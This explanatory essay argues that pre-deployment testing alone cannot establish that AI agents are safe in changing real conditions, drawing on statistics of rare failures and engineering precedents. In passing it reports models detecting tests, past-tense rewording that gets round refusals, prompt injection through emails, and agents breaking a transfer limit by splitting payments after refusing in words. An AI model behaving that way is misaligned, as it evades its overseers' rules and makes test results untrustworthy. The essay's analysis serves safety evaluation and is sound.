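# Why AI systems that act in dynamic environments cannot be validated by pre-deployment testing alone

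## What is the difference between a tested system and a safe one?

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI system, by its developer or an outside assessor, before anyone puts it to use. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat the results as the main evidence for their oversight. But many AI systems now do more than answer questions. They send messages, edit files and spend money, over many steps, in environments that the test writers do not control. Good test results are harder to interpret for such systems, and the first difficulty is that people often use "tested" and "safe" as if they meant the same thing.

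### How an agent works

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. It usually consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and an ordinary program around the model, called a harness, which carries out the actions specified in the model's text.

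Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a short description of the machine on which the agent is working. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Even the list of tools can change during a conversation, because some of the outside servers that supply tools to Codex can change what they offer. Tool calls can also alter files on the machine, so the final message is only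 part of the agent's output, and the main part is often the code it has written or changed.

An imaginary office agent has tools for email, calendar and payments. A user asks it to pay the printer's latest invoice and add the delivery to the calendar. The agent searches the mailbox and reads the printer's message, which contains an amount, an account number and a date. It calls the payment tool with the amount and the account number, reads the confirmation, creates a calendar entry and tells the user that the job is done. This sequence is the agent's trajectory on the task. Every step after the search depends on the contents of an email that somebody outside the company wrote.

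Before release, the developer runs this agent on 3,000 scripted tasks, with made-up mailboxes and a payment tool that moves no real money. The evaluators define harmful actions in advance, such as paying the wrong party or forwarding a confidential message to an outsider, and they find none in the test. The developer then releases the agent, which will handle 200,000 tasks a day. At an even pace, it will complete another 3,000 tasks about every 22 minutes.

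### What developers test

Scripted tasks like these place an agent in an imitation of its workplace so that evaluators can check what it does there. Developers also use benchmarks, red teaming and capability evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited safety benchmarks, consists of 520 prompts, and the evaluator counts the harmful responses. In red teaming, people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of the system, as an attacker would, and often adjust each attempt based on the last. A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon, regardless of what it tends to do in ordinary use.

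Bengio and colleagues report that these pre-release tests led several developers to release new models with extra safeguards in 2025, because the tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

### From "tested" to "safe"

Calling a system tested describes what happened when someone ran it under stated conditions, while calling it safe predicts that its risk of harm will stay below a stated level within stated operating conditions. Those operating conditions include the system's tools, data and permissions, its users, the other systems it interacts with and the environment it runs in.

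A safety claim is incomplete without the conditions it covers and the level of risk it allows. For example, the developer of the office agent might promise that in ordinary company offices, fewer than one task in 100,000 will end in a harmful action. At 200,000 tasks a day, that would still allow an average of nearly two harmful actions daily, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the actions are.

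Before drawing any conclusion from tests about how safe a system will be in use, an evaluator has to establish its harm rate under test conditions. The harm rate is the share of tasks in which the system does something harmful.

| Statement | For the office agent | What the statement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Results seen | 3,000 scripted tasks, no harmful action | An accurate record and a fixed definition of harm |
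| Low harm rate under test conditions | Harmful actions would be rare in any number of further scripted tasks | Enough trials |
| Low harm rate in use | Harmful actions will be rare among 200,000 real tasks a day | Representative conditions, and behaviour unaffected by the test |

The number of trials matters because a system that rarely does harm can pass a short test by luck. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm in each task, it has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without doing any.

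Adding scripted tasks, however many, improves only the estimate for scripted tasks. To estimate the harm rate in use, the evaluator has to assume that the test conditions represent the conditions of use, and Kaur shows mathematically why this assumption matters. Q is the distribution of tasks in the test, P is the distribution of tasks in use, and h is a function that equals 1 when a task ends in harm and 0 when it does not. The harm rate under test conditions is the average of h over Q, and the harm rate in use is the average of h over P. A clean result on n tasks drawn from Q puts an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the average over Q. It puts no limit on the average over P, because all the harm could lie in tasks that are very rare in Q and very common in P. To infer anything about harm in use from the clean result, the evaluator needs a further assumption that links P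 to Q.

Suppose the office agent pays the wrong account whenever a supplier changes its bank details halfway through an email thread. If one scripted task in 100,000 includes such a change, a test of 3,000 tasks will very probably include none. If one real task in 1,000 includes one, the agent will misdirect about 200 payments a day. The agent has the same flaw in both settings, but the tasks that trigger it are 100 times more common in the office.

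To measure how far some tests are from real use, Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and in HarmBench, another safety benchmark, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is limited because the benchmarks imitate attackers, while the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a fairer comparison. The data also consist only of prompts to chatbots, so they do not directly measure how far scripted tasks for an agent are from real ones.

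Even a perfectly representative set of tasks would mislead if the system behaved differently because it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Kaur states a related and broader requirement that good behaviour on the test should carry over to items not in the test. Otherwise, the system may have learned only how to pass the test. Some models have failed to meet this requirement. Researchers got round their trained refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which showed that a clean score on present-tense requests was poor evidence of how the models would respond to the same requests reworded.

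Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. In one example, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The researchers found these errors by studying the models, so the example is stronger evidence against those benchmarks than against testing in general. Evidence from actual use comes from a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

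### Verification and validation

Engineers make a closely related distinction between verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that it is fit for its intended use in real conditions. A system can meet its specification and still be unfit for use if the specification left something out.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, is a clear example of a system failing even though its components worked as specified. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on why accidents happen in complex systems, Leveson recounts that the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines too early. Checking the legs and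 the software separately against their requirements would have found no fault, because the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

The office agent's specification might include a rule that it pays an invoice only when the amount matches a purchase order. Scripted tasks can verify that the agent follows the rule. Validation is needed to determine whether the rule protects a company's money, which depends on who can create purchase orders in that office and whether anybody would notice a false one. A scripted task that closely imitates a real office can provide some of this validation, but it includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

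*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that validating that an AI system works as expected requires measuring it in use. The report calls pre-deployment evaluations valuable, but evaluators mostly run them in controlled environments, which "cannot account for real-world dynamics". AI systems can also respond differently to the same input, so a correct response in a test does not guarantee a correct one later. The report draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, so it is good evidence of what practitioners think, but less direct evidence of how often test results are misleading.

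### Where the argument comes from

Doubts about testing are much older than AI agents. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra expressed them most famously in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), writing that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". His argument concerned a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each of the 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could therefore try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

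Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input when the set of inputs is finite, and that any passing test shows the absence of bugs for the inputs it covered. More importantly, Dijkstra wanted correctness on every input. Safety in the sense of a low harm rate demands less, and sampling can support a claim about a rate. So the remark does not settle the case of the office agent.

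Dijkstra concluded that one should reason from a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Developers of language models cannot yet do this with much confidence. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, according to Bengio and colleagues, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

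Even a perfect component, which would have satisfied Dijkstra, would not satisfy Leveson, because she distinguishes reliability from safety. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a valve by examining the valve. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, which is stricter than the definition above. Safety in this sense is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without information about the plant. Similarly, a gun may be both reliable and safe when someone fires it in a desert, hundreds of miles from other people and animals, but in a crowded mall the same gun is just as reliable and no longer safe.

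Bolin explains that Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply only to its own command tool, and tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A user who connects a new tool could therefore make the agent less safe without changing the model. In a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, a researcher who has applied Leveson's work to AI concludes more generally that a well-performing model is not sufficient for safety and not always necessary. For example, an office where a person approves each payment might be safe even with a fairly poor agent.

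The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the corresponding argument about AI models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They hold that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningful to ask whether an AI system is safe only in a specified context. Their clearest example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be ordinary, with a deadline and a request to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email does not see. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, the model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

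Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, which make up most of the office agent's possible harms. They also accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That dispute is largely about where to put defences. Whatever its outcome, a test that left out the office agent's tools, permissions and users would still be inadequate, because much of the possible harm depends on them.

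### The thesis

A clean result in pre-deployment testing does not by itself establish that an agent will be safe in changing real conditions, because inferring safety in use from a test result relies on assumptions that need support from another source. Specialists in the dependability of computer systems take a similar view of AI in general. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

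Testing is still useful. If evaluators can reproduce a harmful action, they have proved that the system is capable of it, even if the test is not representative of deployment. Kaur disagrees with critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and finds that for common kinds of harm, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size can be substantial evidence. Other things being equal, a company would also have good reason to choose the office agent, with its 3,000 clean tasks, over a rival that nobody had ever run.

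The thesis does not imply that the office agent is dangerous, either. In use, the agent may cause harm far less often than any rate its developer would promise, but the developer does not yet have sufficient grounds to make that promise. Further evidence might provide them, perhaps as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions.

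## How much does a clean test result prove if nothing changes afterwards?

Suppose the developer of the office agent draws the scripted tasks independently from the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose also that the agent behaves the same way in both settings, the evaluators recognise every harmful action, and nobody changes the model, tools or permissions after release. The harm rate under test conditions then equals the harm rate in use, and the only question left is how much evidence 3,000 clean tasks provide about that rate.

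### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's harm rate. The agent completes one task without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p, one looks for the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher harm rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an upper limit at 95% confidence.

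This is the rule of three, which doctors have used for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply it, as regulators require, to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

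For the office agent, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 200,000 tasks a day, the clean test is therefore consistent with up to about 200 harmful actions a day. To support a promise of fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 tasks, the developer would need about 300,000 clean tasks, which is 100 times as many as it ran and about a day and a half of real use. These figures assume that the test found no harmful actions. A single harmful action among the 3,000 tasks would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

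The upper limit of 0.1% is the highest harm rate that the test has not made implausible. It is not a forecast of the agent's true rate, which might be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95% limits to be conservative can go wrong when they feed them into later predictions or decisions. For example, a company that knows its clerks misdirect 0.05% of payments might reject the agent because 0.1% is higher, even though the test has not shown that the agent is worse than the clerks. The paper recommends using all available information about the likely rate, including what was known before the test.

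Some AI researchers already report clean results as upper limits. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a check on an automated evaluator produced no false alarms on 20 components, and the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Many published zeros do not allow the same calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted challenge tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, so neither count can simply be used as n in the rule of three. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even less informative, because it may not mean that the evaluators saw no failures.

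### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit does not show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, so Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. The first is that its risk is elevated, with a harm rate of p_u, and the second is that its risk is acceptable, with a harm rate of r × p_u, where r is a fraction below 1. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, which makes the acceptable harm rate half the elevated one.

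A clean result on n independent trials has probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − r p_u)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r p_u)]ⁿ

An evaluator multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by the ratio Λ₀ to get the odds after it. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 would be strong evidence of acceptable risk.

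How much a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts proves depends on the harm rates being compared. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about 0.07. Someone who started at 50% would then put the probability of elevated risk at about 7%. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, and the same person would move only from 50% to about 44%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. By the exact version of the rule of three, 520 clean prompts support an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

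The formula also gives the number of trials needed for a chosen standard of evidence. If the evaluator wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − r p_u)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u (1 − r)]

The required number of trials is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 are as follows.

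| Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% | p_u = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur derives τ from the odds before the test that the system is unsafe and how much worse it would be to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers unsafe deployment 100 times worse should require the odds to fall to 1 to 100.

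By the same formula, the office agent's 3,000 clean tasks would cut the odds that its harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of about 4.5. This is useful evidence, but the developer's promise concerns a rate of one in 100,000. The same tasks would multiply the odds that the agent has that rate rather than half of it by 0.985, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up giving the higher rate a 49.6% chance.

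Every testing budget has a limit, which Kaur calls N_max. Putting N_max into the sample-size formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can meet the standard:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max (1 − r)]

With a budget of 100,000 trials and the weak standard of halving the odds, this boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below it, no benchmark of this kind within that budget can meet the standard, however varied its prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise this ceiling.

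The boundary is based on an assumption that developers can afford 100,000 trials, and a richer developer could run more. Evaluators can also count milder or borderline failures, which are more common and so easier to measure, but the result then applies to that broader category of harm. Nobody has good estimates of the rates of catastrophic harms, so Kaur does not claim that any particular one lies below the boundary.

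Kaur also finds that a clean result on 520 prompts can be stronger evidence than one observed failure if p_u is above about 0.13%. When p_u is 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. This compares only the amount of evidence, and both results may support the same conclusion. On average, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at a harm rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing just one failure also favours the lower rate. That failure would still prove that the system can fail in that way.

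Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect it less than a quarter of the time. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, so the results could not show whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer.

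### Precedents from aircraft and cars

The same arithmetic applies to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls, but the targets are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

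Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they found them. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held that far.

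Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain these diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so those that remain cause failures less often, are harder to find, and matter less when removed. A fix can also introduce a new fault. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the corrected software for a long time without failure. A developer who repairs the office agent after a failed test therefore cannot simply add the clean tasks from before the repair to those completed after it.

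Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period of perfect operation implies about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give the system an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. For an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure, the system would first need a billion failure-free hours. If we count tasks instead of hours, the office agent would have an even chance of completing another 3,000 tasks without harm, and about a 1.5% chance of completing its first day without harm.

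These figures are so poor partly because the observer knows nothing else about the system. A developer usually knows something, and a strong prior belief can make the result much better, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but testing is limited to 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe it before testing starts.

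A development method's good track record provides only modest support for believing that its next use will succeed. If the method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten gives about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, since a new product is rarely just like the old ones.

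One safety target for self-driving cars is the death rate that people already accept from human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe. Its estimates assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

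| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate below the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. The last figure allows a 20% chance that the test will miss a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate, before the cars go on sale, that they are safe with respect to deaths.

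In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, one participant asks why the report assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in less than six months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The criticism is fair, since a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads also looks much more like deployment than like a test before deployment.

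### Trials that are not independent

All of these calculations treat every trial as a separate piece of evidence. Test writers often produce many tasks by varying a few templates, and an agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle its siblings correctly too. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family go together, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree.

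Suppose the developer of the office agent picked 120 kinds of task at random and wrote 25 variants of each. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 tasks provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises to roughly 0.34%, or 680 harmful actions a day. If all the variants of each kind always succeeded or failed together, the 3,000 tasks would be equivalent to 120 trials, and the limit would be about 2.5%. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate, but positive correlation always makes a clean result more likely at a given harm rate, and so less informative.

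Running the same prompts repeatedly would reveal little about how a model handles other prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models three times on each prompt and found that a small share of the prompts accounted for most of the failures. One model failed in about 32% of its responses. If every prompt had carried the same risk, only about 32% of the prompts would have passed all three runs, but about two-thirds did.

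An agent's steps within a task are also correlated. If the office agent misreads an email in step two, the error can carry through every later step. An evaluator who counted 40 tool calls in each of 3,000 tasks as 120,000 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. It is more suitable to count each trajectory, the full sequence of steps in a task, as one trial. Even trajectories may be correlated if the agent keeps notes between tasks.

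Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs often change gradually, so a system that encounters inputs it can't handle may keep failing for a while. A first failure can corrupt the system's internal state, and conditions can become steadily more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Salako and Zhao show that assuming test outcomes are independent can make reliability claims too optimistic, but they also identify conditions where the effect is small. Correlation is a reason to examine how a test was built, but it does not make every clean result worthless.

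Independence also matters when a developer combines safeguards to reach a very low harm rate. If the office agent attempts a wrong payment in one task in 1,000 and a second model misses one wrong payment in 100, multiplying the rates gives one missed wrong payment in 100,000 tasks. This is valid only if the second model is no more likely to err on the payments that the first gets wrong than on others. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested a similar assumption on 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason for this, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. The developer would have to measure how often both models fail together, and such joint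 failures are again rare.

### Where ordinary tests are large enough

A practical number of tests can provide strong evidence against common harms. A system that does harm in 1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, and that 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show the same for reported crashes. The fleet of 100 cars they assume could cover those distances in two months and one month, although real cars will have some crashes and would then need more miles.

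The most discouraging precedents also concern targets far stricter than anything the office agent's developer has promised. An aircraft system that receives ten inputs a second can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵ under Butler and Finelli's target, whereas the office agent is allowed to do harm in one task in 100,000. Butler and Finelli themselves make an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could show in about 16 days that a system handling one input a month meets the target.

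The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and a company whose agent handles 200,000 real tasks a day could probably pay for 300,000 scripted ones. Adaptive red teaming and forecasts of rare behaviour may also yield more information per trial.

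However, Littlewood and Strigini add that once a test is this large, other doubts matter more than the number of trials, such as whether the simulation and the method of judging results are trustworthy. Nobody could closely check 300,000 trajectories by hand, so the office agent's developer would have to rely on an automatic grader. If that grader missed half of all harmful actions, a clean result on 300,000 tasks would support an upper limit of one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. The developer would also need many known examples of harmful actions to measure how often the grader misses them.

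## What changes when a tested system starts to act in the world?

The upper limit of 0.1% on the office agent's harm rate applies only while real tasks resemble the scripted ones and the agent remains the same as when it was tested. In a working office, neither condition lasts long. Suppliers change their bank details, staff come and go, and software companies update the programs the agent uses. A difference between the situations in a test and those in real use is called a distribution shift. An agent can also cause one itself, because each action affects what it encounters next.

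### Where change comes from

An administrator could give the office agent a new tool in minutes, such as one for sharing files with people outside the company. The agent could then take harmful and harmless actions that were impossible during the test, so the test provides no evidence of how often it would take them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) examines an extreme version of this change by comparing models that had no tools with the same models given a payment tool. A rule limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. Without the tool, the older open model Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rule, but with the tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model refused in conversation to transfer $2,000 but sent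 two payments of $1,000 once it had the tool.

A model without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, so this experiment compares what models say with what they do. It therefore shows that refusals in conversation are poor evidence of restraint with tools, but it does not show how well a test with some tools predicts behaviour with more. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents the same mismatch within single responses. Even under standing instructions that stressed safety, models refused a request in words but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway in 219 cases.

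Live data is another source of change, because anyone can send an email to a real mailbox, while only the test writers could put text into the scripted ones. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in an email, web page or document, hoping an agent will treat it as an instruction. The attack can work because the harness adds whatever the agent reads to the same prompt as the user's request, and models do not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can also revise the text until it works, so the emails that cause harm may become more common because they are effective.

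*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) tested agents on imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Some tasks included planted instructions, such as an order, placed in the document the agent was reviewing, to delete a section. Others tempted agents to leak confidential data or obey an impostor. Agents given full guidance on using the services took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%. These tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not apply to ordinary office work. The researchers also had to correct 11 recurring kinds of bug in their imitations after comparing them with the real services, which shows how easily a simulated tool can differ from the real one.

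Users phrase requests in ways the test writers did not think of, and they ask for tasks nobody planned for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They measure robustness to such changes by dividing an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its original accuracy, capping the score at 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, which combines robustness with consistency and an agent's ability to predict its own failures.

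Automated systems can also interact to create situations that none of them would produce alone. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen watched the price of a book about flies rise to more than $23 million on Amazon. One seller's program kept its price just below a rival's, while the rival's program kept its price about 27% above the first seller's, so every round of updates raised both. Either program would have passed a test against a rival with fixed prices. The office agent could enter a similar loop with a supplier's agent, for example if each kept answering the other's proposed delivery date with a new one.

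An agent that keeps notes between tasks changes as it works, and its notes can become outdated. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 200 versions of the tools and data behind an online shop, and 20 versions of an airline booking system. Methods for reusing experience from earlier versions often reduced the number of tool calls, but the agents also completed less of their work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable procedures that agents store, warns that a correct procedure can fail without being altered if the tools or data formats around it change. An agent can also lose information it needs. *ClawsBench* recounts a case in which software shortened a long history to fit the model's input limit and removed the agent's safety instructions, after which the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

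Learning could also alter the model itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, keep changing in response to users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them with legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns that giving way tends to satisfy people, so it refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. The results of the original refusal test then apply only to an earlier version of the model. The essay notes that the most advanced models do not yet learn from users this way at scale. Developers freeze the weights before release and change them only in separate updates.

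Those updates can still surprise a company that builds on someone else's model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update released models. The software around a model can also change while its weights stay the same. *Mind the GAP* reports that different standing instructions could make the same model appear 57 percentage points safer or more dangerous. An office agent's developer might revise such instructions to make the agent more polite, without considering that this could also affect how it handles payments.

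### Errors that lead to new situations

An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, whereas a model's answers to separate questions do not affect which question follows. If the office agent opens the wrong supplier's record, it next reads that supplier's payment history. It may then write to the wrong person, receive a puzzled reply and try to resolve a dispute that it created. Every step after the first may be a reasonable response to what the agent sees, yet no scripted task may have included a situation like this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the consequences of such an early mistake may become visible only at the end of the task.

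Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem mathematically for programs that learn by imitating an expert. One of their examples was a program that learned to drive in a video game from a person's driving. Suppose that the program chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. If J is the total expected cost of a task with T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

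J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The number of extra wrong steps can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the program's inability to recover from an error. In a task of T steps with an error rate of ε per step, the probability that the first error occurs at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the program never recovers, it gets that step and all the later ones wrong, a total of T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives an average of about εT²/2 wrong steps when εT is small. The following figures assume an error rate of one in 1,000.

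| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if errors do not affect later steps | Expected wrong steps if the first error spoils all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

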